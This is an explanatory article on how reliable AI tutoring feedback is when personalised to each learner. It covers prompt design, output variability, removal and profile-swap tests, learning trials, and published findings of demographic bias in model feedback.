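# Reliability of AI tutoring feedback personalised to each learner

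## What personalised feedback is and what makes it trustworthy

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines feedback as information about how well a person has done or understood something. It can come from a teacher, a classmate, a book, or the learner checking an answer. Personalised feedback also takes into account the particular learner, for instance their level or past mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a new comment on every student's work. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) points out that in a course with several hundred students, the realistic alternative is often no individual comment at all.

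Suppose a student has to solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. The 3 multiplies both terms in the brackets, which gives 6x + 12 − 2 = 16 and then x = 1. This student multiplies only the first term, writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, and gets x = 7/3 with no other mistakes. The system's notes show the student has made the same error twice before.

A tutor could respond in quite different ways. Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels, according to what it addresses.

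| Level | What the comment addresses | A comment on this student's work |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right and what is missing | "x = 7/3 is not correct. Your second term should be 12." |
| Process | The method behind the work | "Before you multiply out, draw an arrow from the 3 to every term in the brackets." |
| Self-regulation | How learners check and steer their own work | "Put your x back into the original equation. Do the two sides agree?" |
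| Self | The learner as a person | "You are good at algebra." |

Hattie and Timperley judged comments about the person the least effective and found that praising the person weakens a correction given at the same time. Process and self-regulation comments did most for deep understanding. Here the self-regulation comment would let the student find the error alone, since x = 7/3 makes the left side 24 instead of 16. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations on learning. They advised against treating feedback as a single kind of treatment because the effects varied so much between studies. Much of the difference depended on how much information the feedback carried, so a comment can be true and still teach very little. When Herklotz and colleagues examined feedback that GPT-4 had written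 for a statistics mock exam, they found that most of it explained why an answer was right or wrong, and advice on learning strategies or self-checking was much rarer.

### From hand-built rules to language models

Computer tutoring is much older than language models. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, describes how a few researchers in the early 1970s tried to reproduce human tutoring with artificial intelligence. The programs that followed used rules that people wrote by hand. The LISP Tutor, which taught programming, had 475 rules for common student errors.

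Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, explains how this worked in Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs that about 500,000 US students were using each year at the time. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. After each step a student takes, the program runs its rules to generate all the reasonable next steps, and accepts the student's step if it is among them. Developers write some rules to produce mistakes. In a small tutor for adding fractions, a rule with "BUG" in its name adds the two denominators together, as many students do. For the equation above, a developer would write a rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets. Its output, 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, would match the student's line and trigger a message about that error.

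These programs also kept a learner model, an explicit estimate of which skills the student has mastered, usually computed by knowledge tracing. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes this design as two loops. The inner loop responds to each step the student takes and can update the learner model, and the outer loop uses that model to choose the next exercise.

This feedback was easy to vouch for because a person had written every message, the matching rule showed why the student received it, and the same step under the same conditions produced the same words. A rule could be wrong, but once somebody noticed, one correction fixed it for everyone.

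Aleven cites estimates that these programs took 200 to 300 hours of skilled work for each hour of instruction. They also gave little help with errors they had not been written to recognise. VanLehn gives a typical default message for such cases: "Incorrect. See if you can find your error and fix it."

Language models removed most of that labour because they can comment in ordinary language on errors that no author foresaw, in almost any subject. But Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024) point out in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* that developers could steer GPT-4 only through its prompt, and that it could state false things with confidence. Systems built on language models often dropped the learner model too. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that a language model on its own neither builds nor maintains an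 explicit estimate of what a student knows. It has only the description of the student that someone gives it.

Some designs fall in between, such as a tutor for word problems by Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, in which people set the teaching strategy and a language model fills in the solution steps and the wording. One version generates all its messages in advance, so a teacher can read every one before any student does, but the messages fit the actual conversation less well. A second version generates them live, with the recent conversation in the prompt, so a teacher can't check them first.

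### What goes into the prompt

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it writes. Students rarely see it. A program creates the prompt for each request by filling in the gaps in a template. A prompt for personalised feedback can have six parts: the task, the student's answer, subject material, a learner profile, the earlier conversation and the teaching instructions.

Subject material is the topic knowledge that the designers supply, such as a correct solution, a marking guide, a list of common misconceptions or a passage that the program retrieves from the course textbook. The learner profile is the description of the student that the program draws from the learner record. The record is the information that the system stores about that student and updates after each session. It may hold hundreds of entries, of which the profile includes only the few that somebody thought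 relevant.

For the student with the equation, a short but complete prompt could look like this:

> Teaching instructions: Write feedback for a student learning to solve linear equations. Say whether the answer is correct. Point to the first wrong step and ask one question that helps the student fix it. Do not reveal the value of x. Use only the information below, and at most 70 words.
>
> Task: Solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16.
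>
> Subject material: Correct solution: 6x + 12 − 2 = 16, then 6x + 10 = 16, then 6x = 6, then x = 1. Common misconception: the student multiplies only the first term in the brackets.
>
> Learner profile: On two earlier exercises this student multiplied only the first term in the brackets.
>
> Earlier conversation: The student asked how to begin. The tutor suggested removing the brackets.
>
> Student's answer: 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, then 6x + 2 = 16, then 6x = 14, then x = 7/3.

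A good reply might be: "Not quite. In your first line, you multiplied 2x by 3 but left the 4 as it was. You did the same in two earlier exercises, so it's worth checking for. What does the 3 do to each term in the brackets?"

Real systems include only some of these parts. Herklotz and colleagues studied StudyLabs, a platform that sent GPT-4 the task, the correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's solution. Its standing instructions also included the line "Tailor your explanations to the student's level of understanding", but none of the four items separately described the student, so the model had to infer the level from the exam answer. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025), the source of the example equation used here, took its material from Lynnette, a rule-based algebra tutor. The prompts contained the problem, the student's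 correct and incorrect steps, any hints on display, the next step Lynnette suggested, the skills involved, and the messages between the student and a parent who was helping. They covered the current exercise in detail but did not include errors on earlier exercises. Both systems adapt to the student's work with little or no information about the student's past, so their results are limited evidence about feedback that relies on a profile.

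### How the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose a reply has reached "Look again at the", and the model assigns 60% to "brackets" and 40% to "4". Either word is reasonable, but "4" nearly gives the error away, while "brackets" leaves the student something to find. The rest of the reply then builds on the word drawn.

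A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the odds stay at 60 to 40. At T = 0.5 they become about 69 to 31, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely word approaches 1. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gives the standard account that, in theory, a temperature of zero removes all chance from the draw.

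A model can give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The text one student receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *GYROval* (2026) reports that in the lab's own test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Settings that enforce this reduce the server's throughput by about a third, and commercial model-hosting services do not guarantee it.

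How much the text varies depends on the model and the settings. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of distinct outputs when a model received the same prompt repeatedly. At temperature zero, the share was about 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, two small models that are no longer current, and the differing texts still had most of their words in common. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Altering the prompts at temperature zero raised the share for gpt-4o-mini to 57%. Adding a learner profile also alters the prompt, so the reply may change for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner.

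According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the rounding effects are negligible when the model gives a token a probability near 0 or 1 but significant when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and longer answers expose more tokens to them. Feedback is fairly long and can begin in many equally good ways, so some variation in wording is to be expected. Whether this variation matters depends on what else changes with the wording.

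### Accuracy, consistency and supported explanation

Herklotz and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as a teacher's willingness to rely on a system and accept the risk of doing so. Three properties of the feedback affect whether that reliance is justified, and a reply can have any one of them without the others.

Accuracy means that what the feedback says is true, both about the subject and about the student's work. The reply "You removed the brackets correctly, but your last division is wrong" is wrong about the work, because the student made the error when removing the brackets and correctly divided 14 by 6 to get 7/3. A reply claiming that 7/3 must be wrong because equations like this have whole-number solutions is wrong about the subject. The false reason is harder to spot because 7/3 is in fact the wrong answer.

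Consistency means that the same work, with the same relevant learner information, receives equivalent feedback each time. Two replies are equivalent if they give the same verdict, identify the same error and offer about the same amount of help, even if the wording differs. Suppose the program sends the prompt above twice. The first reply is a question about what the 3 does to each term in the brackets, and the second is a full solution down to x = 1. Both are accurate, but they aren't equivalent, because the second gives the student a solution to copy instead of a step to think through. Feedback can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it identifies the division as the error every time.

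An explanation is supported if a reader can trace every claim in it to the student's work, the learner record or the subject material. For example, "You left the 4 unchanged" is supported because the student's first line shows it. But if the prompt contains no information about speed, then "You made this mistake because you were rushing" is unsupported. The student may have been rushing, but neither the student nor the teacher can check the claim, and it presents a guess about a child's habits as an observation.

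Supported feedback can still be false. If the learner record wrongly attributes another student's errors to this one, it supports the statement "That also happened in two earlier exercises" even though the statement is untrue. A teacher can check the text of an explanation against its sources, but a supported explanation does not reveal how the model arrived at its reply. Hooshyar and colleagues warn against reading a model's explanations as a faithful account of the computation behind them.

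### Which differences between students are faults

StudyLabs had no learner profile, so consistency there means that students who give identical answers should get comparable guidance. Herklotz and colleagues described the standard in much the same way and worried that failing to meet it would lead to unequal learning opportunities.

A profile complicates the standard because only some of its details should change the help a student gets. A second student who hands in the same lines, ending in x = 7/3, but has never made this error before probably needs only a brief pointer to the brackets. The student with two earlier errors has reason to hear about the pattern and get a method for avoiding it. The two replies should differ, which is the purpose of the profile. A third student might hand in the same lines and have the same two earlier errors, with a profile that also mentions a love of football.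 An example about football might do no harm, but if this student gets the full solution while the first gets a question, the system has given different amounts of help for no good reason. Other details are harder to classify. A student learning the language of instruction may need shorter sentences, but the error is still in the same line.

Even the verdict on a step can sometimes legitimately differ between students. VanLehn defines an incorrect step as one that the tutor should comment on, given its current goals for that student, so the same step may be correct for one student and incorrect for another. Jumping straight from the original equation to 6x = 6 is mathematically valid, but a teacher may accept it from a confident student and still want every line from one who is practising brackets. The answer x = 7/3, however, is wrong for every student. VanLehn adds that in most tutoring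 systems correctness did not vary between students.

The definition of consistency depends on what counts as "relevant", which no measurement can settle. Somebody with teaching experience has to decide, before any testing, what each entry in the profile may change. For example, earlier errors might affect the amount of help and the choice of method, while a hobby might affect only the choice of example. Without such a decision, two people can look at the same pair of replies and disagree about whether the difference is good teaching or unfair treatment.

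Random sampling makes the comparison even harder. If two students with different profiles each receive one reply and the replies differ, the cause may be the profiles or chance. Separating the two requires measuring how much replies vary by chance, as Borchers and Shou did when comparing prompts. Replies can also be too similar, which is easier to miss because nothing looks wrong. If the student with two earlier errors and the student with none keep receiving interchangeable replies, the feedback isn't personalised, even if its wording and verdicts are consistent.

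## Deciding whether learner information is worth adding

Somebody has to store every detail in a learner profile, keep it correct and protect it. So before choosing which details to include, a designer should find out whether a profile changes the feedback at all. It is much harder to establish whether the change helps anyone learn.

### The removal test

The removal test consists of deleting one item from the prompt to see whether the feedback changes as it should. In the prompt for 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, take the profile line "On two earlier exercises this student multiplied only the first term in the brackets." The test then has five steps:

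1. Before generating anything, write down what the line should change. Here, replies should more often give the student a way to catch the error next time. The verdict on x = 7/3 and the location of the error should stay the same.
2. Send the full prompt 20 times and keep every reply.
3. Delete the line, leave the rest of the prompt exactly as it was, and send it another 20 times.
4. Mix the 40 replies and ask a teacher to mark each one for the features from step 1, without knowing which prompt produced it. (Some replies will give themselves away by mentioning the earlier exercises.)
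5. Compare the counts.

The repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one reply from each version proves very little. Here are some invented results:

| What the reply does | With the line (of 20) | Without the line (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Says that 7/3 is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Places the error in the first line | 20 | 19 |
| Gives a way to catch the error next time | 14 | 5 |
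| Reveals that x = 1 | 1 | 1 |

This would be a good outcome. If the line had no effect, a gap as wide as 14 against 5 would appear in only about one in a hundred tests. The verdict and the location of the error have hardly changed. If the last row had instead risen from 1 to 9, the line would also have changed the feedback, but in an unwanted way.

Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, and even a trivial edit can change the wording of a reply. One way to check for this is to generate a third set of replies with the original line replaced by one of similar length that contains nothing useful, such as "This student has completed two earlier exercises in this course." If these replies look like the ones generated without the original line, its content made the difference.

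Overlap between items is easier to miss. The example prompt names the bracket error in both the profile and the list of misconceptions, and the student's first line shows it too. If the designer deletes only the misconception, the model can still find the error in the other two places, so the replies may not change even if the model had been using the deleted item. It is better to delete overlapping items together and then restore them one at a time.

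### Five items removed from real tutoring prompts

Borchers and Shou ran a removal test on 75 scenarios from a pilot study in which ten student-parent pairs worked with the algebra tutor Lynnette. Each scenario was a 30-second piece of the tutor's log, in which the student might be progressing, making a mistake or chatting with the parent. For each one, the model had to suggest three messages the parent could send.

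For every scenario, the researchers wrote one complete prompt and five copies, each missing a different item. The five items were the student's correct steps, the student's incorrect steps, the next step Lynnette suggested, any hints shown and the skills involved in the current step. They sent all six versions to Llama3-8B, which can run on an ordinary computer, the larger Llama3-70B and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 75 scenarios produced 1,350 responses (75 × 6 × 3).

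To compare them, the researchers converted each response into a text embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so the distance between two lists indicates how much the meaning differs. For each item, they averaged the distance between the response to the full prompt and the response to the prompt without that item. They then estimated what chance would produce by pooling the two sets of 75 responses, pairing them at random and averaging the distances again, 1,000 times over. The effect size is

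d = (observed average distance − mean of the shuffled averages) / standard deviation of the shuffled averages.

A positive value means that deleting the item moved the responses further than random pairing did.

| Model | Correct steps | Incorrect steps | Next step | Hints | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | −1.86 | −1.21 | −0.75 | −1.97 | −2.00 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.19 | 2.36 | −1.39 | −1.88 | −1.37 |
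| GPT-4o | −1.66 | 0.33 | −1.68 | −2.16 | −1.90 |

Only one of the fifteen removals had a statistically significant effect. Llama3-70B's suggestions changed when the student's incorrect steps were removed from the prompt (p = .035). Even that evidence is weak, because a strict correction for fifteen tests would lower the significance threshold to about .003. Borchers and Shou concluded that most of the models adapted very little to the information they received.

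The data don't quite support that conclusion. Random pairing mostly matches advice about one equation with advice about another, and such pairs already differ a lot. A deletion could change the advice noticeably and still score negative, because the new advice would be closer to the original than advice on a different problem. Twelve of the fifteen scores are negative. The method could therefore detect only very large changes, and a low score doesn't prove that a model ignored an item. The items also overlapped, since a hint, a suggested step and a skill label can all point to the same move. Because each prompt produced only one response, there is also no measure of how much the advice would have varied with nothing removed.

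The quality scores are more useful for deciding whether to add learner profiles. A classifier built to assess tutors labelled 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as sound, 55% of GPT-4o's and 47% of Llama3-70B's. The margins of error are 11 to 14 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, Llama3-70B had the lowest score even though it was the only model whose advice clearly depended on the student's errors. Llama3-8B had the highest score, but it often gave prompts that suit almost any situation, such as "Tell me what you think you should do next", and it supplied the required three suggestions only 35% of the time. Reacting to information about a student therefore seems to be a separate ability from teaching that student well.

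All three models date from 2024 and have newer replacements, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would do. But the researchers published their code, so anyone choosing a model can run the same test on it. The results would be easier to interpret if "chance" meant the variation between repeated replies to the same prompt.

### Profiles that change the style

The prompts in that study contained no learner profile. Basu, Kakar and Goel (2026) tested one in *A Prompt-Engineering Approach to … Micro-Level Personalization*, using Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant at the Georgia Institute of Technology that answers questions using retrieved course material. The profile recorded the student's self-rated level (beginner, intermediate or expert) and five preferences with two options each, such as concise or verbose and technical or high-level, which gives 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible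 profiles.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 answer 30 real questions from a course on artificial intelligence, each with every student profile and once with none, which gave 2,910 answers. A typical prompt described the student as a beginner who wanted a technical and concise answer, in a "sensory" style, and who processed information reflectively.

The answers to a question stayed close in meaning, but their wording varied a lot. Asking for verbose answers made them longer, and asking for technical answers made them harder to read. Five current and former students of the course then rated 13 versions of the answers to six questions. They could tell technical answers from non-technical ones, and "active" answers from "reflective" ones. But the student's self-rated level, the only item that described how much the student knew, had no significant effect on how complex the raters found an answer.

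The profile changed the style of the answers, but it is unknown whether it helped anyone learn, because the five participants only evaluated the answers. Basu and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan a pilot in real courses for summer 2027.

A model that writes less when given the word "concise" is following an instruction, even if the word looks like a description of the student. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) has a similar result. Its benchmark scores how well different tutoring styles suit each of sixteen invented student profiles. Only three profiles had one dominant favourite, and in all three the student had explicitly asked for that style. For instance, the software engineer wanted a small worked example, and the tutor that specialised in worked examples came first on 78% of questions. If a student wants short answers, a "short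 answers" setting is simpler than a profile and easier for the student to change.

### Does a different reply help anyone learn?

Even additions that sound helpful can make feedback less effective. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, gave 321 Japanese high school students seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. GPT-5 had written six comments in advance for every answer option, one plain and five with something added. For each question, the system chose one of these six designs at random, and students who answered wrongly read the comment and tried again.

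| Design | What it adds to the plain comment | Correct on the second try |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 64.2% |
| Keywords | Brackets around important terms | 58.2% |
| Coverage | All the reasoning needed for the answer | 52.9% |
| Novelty | Knowledge beyond the course | 52.1% |
| Positivity | Praise and encouragement | 48.6% |
| Actionability | Concrete revision steps and checklists | 46.9% |

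These figures exclude 29 of the 222 comments because they gave the answer away. The plain version did significantly better than the Novelty, Positivity and Actionability versions, but its lead over Keywords and Coverage could be due to chance. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the extra material gave students more to process when they only needed to know what was wrong.

The prompts contained no learner profile, despite the words "learner-aware" in the title. The students filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers later sorted them into three groups and compared how each group had rated the comments. Some ratings differed between groups. For example, the group with low extraversion and high neuroticism found the praise-heavy comments less clear. But all three groups rated the keyword version well, and the researchers warn against concluding that each personality type prefers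 its own kind of feedback. They didn't test whether matching comments to personality improves the second attempt, so the study gives no direct support for putting personality in a prompt.

The study does show that students' opinions are a poor substitute for results. Students rated the comments with checklists among the top three on four of the six scales, but those comments led to the fewest correct second attempts. Even a correct second attempt is weak evidence of learning, because students make it moments after reading a comment about the same question.

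A better test is one that students take later, without help. *Launched*, a notice from Eedi, a company that runs a mathematics platform for schools, describes a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students improved while they had an unrestricted AI tutor. When they later took a test without it, they did worse than students who had never had access.

Measures of engagement also don't show whether students learned more. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) built a program that chose a tutoring prompt to suit the subject and the conversation, and tested it with 359 high school students. When the program always chose the prompt it predicted would work best, 19.1% of conversations led to an exercise, about the same as the comparison system's 19.6%. When it chose partly at random, 28.1% did. More practice may well be useful, but the experiment did not measure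 what the students learned.

Higher test scores may not show that a tool works if students choose how much to use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may have been more motivated to begin with. Jing Liu, who studied Goblins, also ran an experiment at the University of Maryland in which 15 of 30 professors were randomly assigned to add an AI assistant to their classes. The assistant reduced engagement and lowered students' grades.

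None of these studies compares the same tutor with and without a student's history, while measuring learning. Eedi has designed a trial that does.

### A trial of what the student's history adds

Eedi runs the trial with Google DeepMind, following a smaller one they carried out in 2025. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the public registration, sets out the plan. Students in Years 8 to 10, aged roughly 12 to 15, answer multiple-choice questions on the platform. Each student is randomly assigned to a group, or arm, which determines what happens after a wrong answer.

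| Arm | Help after a wrong answer | Planned students |
|---|---|---|
| Static content | Fixed explanations and practice | 225 |
| AI with session context | An AI tutor that receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception | 375 |
| AI with student history | The same information, plus past performance, earlier misconceptions and position in the curriculum | 375 |
| Human tutor | A tutor working without AI | 225 |

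The trial's registration lists 1,200 students in 10 UK schools. In its later launch notice, Eedi put the number at 1,525, over 12 weeks. The main outcome is each student's score on STAR Maths, a standardised test from Renaissance, adjusted for their starting score. This is a much better measure of learning than ratings or time spent on the platform. The trial also records whether students answer a similar question correctly just after the tutoring, which could help explain any difference in the final scores.

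Eedi Labs prioritised comparing the two AI arms. According to its registered power calculation, the trial has a 99.2% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a 58.6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. If learner history raises scores by only 0.1, the trial will miss the gain about four times in ten.

An effect of 0.1 would move an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the Goblins study, equated 0.11 with about three months of extra learning. So even if the trial finds no significant difference, there could still be a gain that schools would care about.

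The registered power of 58.6% also seems slightly high for the planned numbers. Eedi Labs assumed that starting scores and other background data would explain half of the variation in final scores. With 375 students per arm, a standard calculation then gives about 49% power to detect an effect of 0.1. Reaching 58.6% takes roughly 480 students per arm. That is close to the number each arm would have if Eedi Labs divided 1,525 students in the same proportions, so it may have based its calculation on 1,525 students.

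Even a clear result will need careful interpretation. Eedi links each wrong option to a particular misconception, so the AI tutor with only session context already starts with a precise diagnosis. Learner history may add little to that, but it may add more in a system that has to work out the error. Human tutors also check every AI message in both arms before it reaches the student, and they may remove some of the differences the history would have made. The launch notice doesn't specify whether these tutors see the history. If they do, an improvement could come from better decisions by the tutors as much as from better prompts.

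Eedi promised results for summer 2026. The registry entry contains no outcomes because it dates from April, before the tutoring was complete. Anyone about to build a learner profile should first check whether Eedi has published the results.

### How accurate tutoring can still teach less

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reported a study that found AI mathematics teaching fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, which is a demanding comparison. Tes's *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned about the lack of evidence for AI tutors, which the UK government plans to provide for disadvantaged students.

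For the student with the equation, a full solution would be accurate but leave nothing to work out. "Check your brackets" is also accurate, but it may be too vague for someone who has made the same mistake three times. Good teaching depends on accuracy, but also on what the student needs now and what the tutor does if the first attempt fails.

Software can also respond to the wrong difficulty. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl using Amira, an AI reading tutor. When she stumbled over "usually", the program had her repeat the word and spend time on its definition. According to her mother, she knew what it meant and had only failed to decode the letters, so no definition would have helped. A learner profile could be useful here, because the same stumble can come from weak vocabulary or weak decoding, and earlier reading sessions might show which is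 more likely.

Other advantages of a human tutor are harder to put in a prompt. In a separate University of Cambridge experiment, Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan gave students aged 16 to 18 difficult mathematics questions. Each student had support from a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search (Downes, 2026, *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*). *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (University of Cambridge, 2025), written while the research was under way, describes a sequence of eight questions and says the researchers were interested in effort, perseverance, resilience and the willingness to seek challenges.

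A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), gives some results from a comparison of human tutors with an AI tutor made by the nonprofit Khan Academy. The AI may have helped students keep up their effort, but human tutors were better at helping them master hard problems and at reducing stress. Both gave hints and withheld the answers, so any advantage the AI had can't have come simply from giving solutions away. The analysis covered the answers of 149 students at one college in two 20-minute rounds, which is too little to show how the methods compare over a school year.

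Downes suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines may offer a different kind of support. If motivation is the main reason for the gap between human and machine tutoring, a list of a student's past errors will do little to close it.

### A rule for adding a profile

Start with the task, the student's answer and good subject material, and leave the profile out. Add one piece of learner information at a time, and keep it only if it meets these conditions:

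1. A teacher can name the decision about the help that it should change, and the student's current work doesn't already settle that decision.
2. In a removal test with repeated replies, it produces the intended change and leaves the verdict and the location of the error intact.
3. Teachers who don't know which prompt produced which reply judge the replies with the information to be better teaching. Better still, students who received them do better on a later question without help.

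The two earlier bracket errors meet the first condition, because the current answer can't show whether the latest error is a slip or a habit, and a habit needs a different kind of help. A love of football doesn't meet this condition. Information that changes only the tone or length of feedback can become a setting the student controls, but nobody should advertise it as improving learning.

Most schools have too few students to run the final check on standardised test scores. Under Eedi Labs' assumption about background data, a trial needs about 785 students with the profile and another 785 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. A school can still run the removal test, ask teachers to compare the replies, and rely on large published trials for the effect on learning. It should repeat the removal test whenever the model changes, because information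 that improved one model's feedback may make no difference to the next model's.

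## Choosing learner details and testing them for bias

"English language learner" would easily meet the first of those conditions, because a teacher can name a change it should lead to, namely plainer language in the feedback. But a model given that label may also comment less on the student's ideas. So deciding what each detail may change also has to include deciding what it must not change.

### What each kind of detail may change

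| Kind of detail | Example | What it may change | What it must leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of knowledge | "Multiplied only the first term in the brackets on two earlier exercises" | The amount of help, the method, whether to mention a pattern | The verdict on this answer and the location of the error |
| Support needs | "Follows written steps best when they are short and numbered" | Sentence length, vocabulary, layout | Which problems the feedback raises and how much thinking it asks for |
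| Motivation | "Stopped after the first hint in three of the last four sessions" | The opening, the size of the first step, the choice of example | Whether the student hears about a serious error |
| Identity | Race, gender, first language, disability | Nothing by itself | Everything in the other rows |

The first three examples describe something a student did or something that helps. Labels are riskier, because "unmotivated" is somebody's opinion of a student and "has a learning disability" gives the model no guidance on what to do differently. If a disability or a first language creates a need, the profile can describe that need. "Below standard in this class" doesn't identify any skill, although it looks like evidence of knowledge, so the model has to guess what the student gets wrong.

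Designers can describe a learner in some detail without mentioning identity. *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?* (2026) built six learner profiles from the statistics of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Each profile recorded the student's attitude to learning, confidence, earlier coverage of the topic and test score. The tutoring prompt in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the report on Eedi's first trial with Google, had slots for the diagnosed misconception and the student's predicted performance. It also had a slot for the student's first name, which can suggest gender and ethnicity.

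### The profile swap test

The removal test shows whether a detail does its job. The profile swap test looks for side effects, by keeping the student's work fixed and changing the profile to see whether the feedback changes when it should not. It has six steps:

1. Choose one field to test and a few dozen pieces of student work, including some correct answers.
2. Write profiles that differ only in that field: one with the value under test, one with a contrasting value if there is an obvious one, and one that leaves the field out. Without the last version, a tester can't tell whether one group is getting less than usual or the other is getting more.
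3. Ask a teacher to list the problems in each piece of work in order of importance, and to write down what the field may change.
4. Generate several replies for every combination of work and profile, and run the version without the field twice to measure chance variation.
5. Hide the profiles and have a teacher mark each reply. The marks should cover the verdict, the listed problems it raises, how much of the solution it gives away, what the student has to do next and any praise.
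6. Compare replies to the same piece of work. Look for differences that keep going in one direction and are larger than those between the two identical runs.

The rest of the profile should be as full as it will be in real use, since a label may matter more when the model has little other information about the student. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk et al. (2026) tested 14 demographic descriptions and a neutral "a student" at nine levels of detail, from the description alone to a full set of metrics, and collected 243,000 responses from six models. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, which anyone testing several fields needs to do because about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference will look significant at the usual threshold.

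### The same essays with different labels

The most detailed swap test of written feedback is in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026). It used 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B commented on all of them.

The baseline prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write the comments that would "best address the student's needs". A marked prompt added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." Most labels also had a comparison prompt with a contrasting sentence, such as "The student is White" or "The student is motivated to succeed in this class." For English language learners and students with a learning disability, the baseline prompt was the comparison.

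They then looked for words that one version used more than the other. If a word makes up a share p of all the words in a set of comments, its odds are p / (1 − p). The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds in the two sets:

log-odds ratio = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

If "great" makes up 2% of the words in one set and 1% in the other, the result is about 0.70, and it would be 0 if the shares were equal. Rare words can produce large ratios by chance, so the calculation pulls their estimates towards their frequencies in both sets combined. Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives a z-score. Tan and colleagues kept words with a z-score beyond ±1.96 and at least 30 occurrences, removed words that belonged to the essay topics, and listed the top 20 that were significant for more than one model. They then calculated the share of each version's words that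 came from the list.

| Label in the prompt | Some words that became more common | Share of listed words at baseline | Estimated share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | should, spelling, grammar, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| English language learner | formal, vocabulary, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, great, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | great, powerful, personal, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
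| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Comments on the same essays changed with the student's label. GPT-3.5 used the phrase "girls like us" in a comment to a student labelled "female". GPT-4o suggested "family responsibilities" as an example to a student labelled Hispanic, and advised a student labelled Asian to capitalise the "i" in "i think" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". Comments to students labelled "White" more often addressed evidence and the structure of the argument. Students labelled "high achievement" got suggestions for developing their ideas, while those labelled "low achievement" got short corrections of spelling and grammar.

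Tan and colleagues connect these results with two patterns that earlier research found in human teachers. In positive feedback bias, teachers, especially White teachers, praise the work of minority students too much. In feedback withholding bias, they leave out substantial criticism, sometimes for fear of appearing racist. The label "Black" made "great" and "excellent" more common in the feedback and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less common. A student who gets such feedback may feel encouraged but has less guidance for revising.

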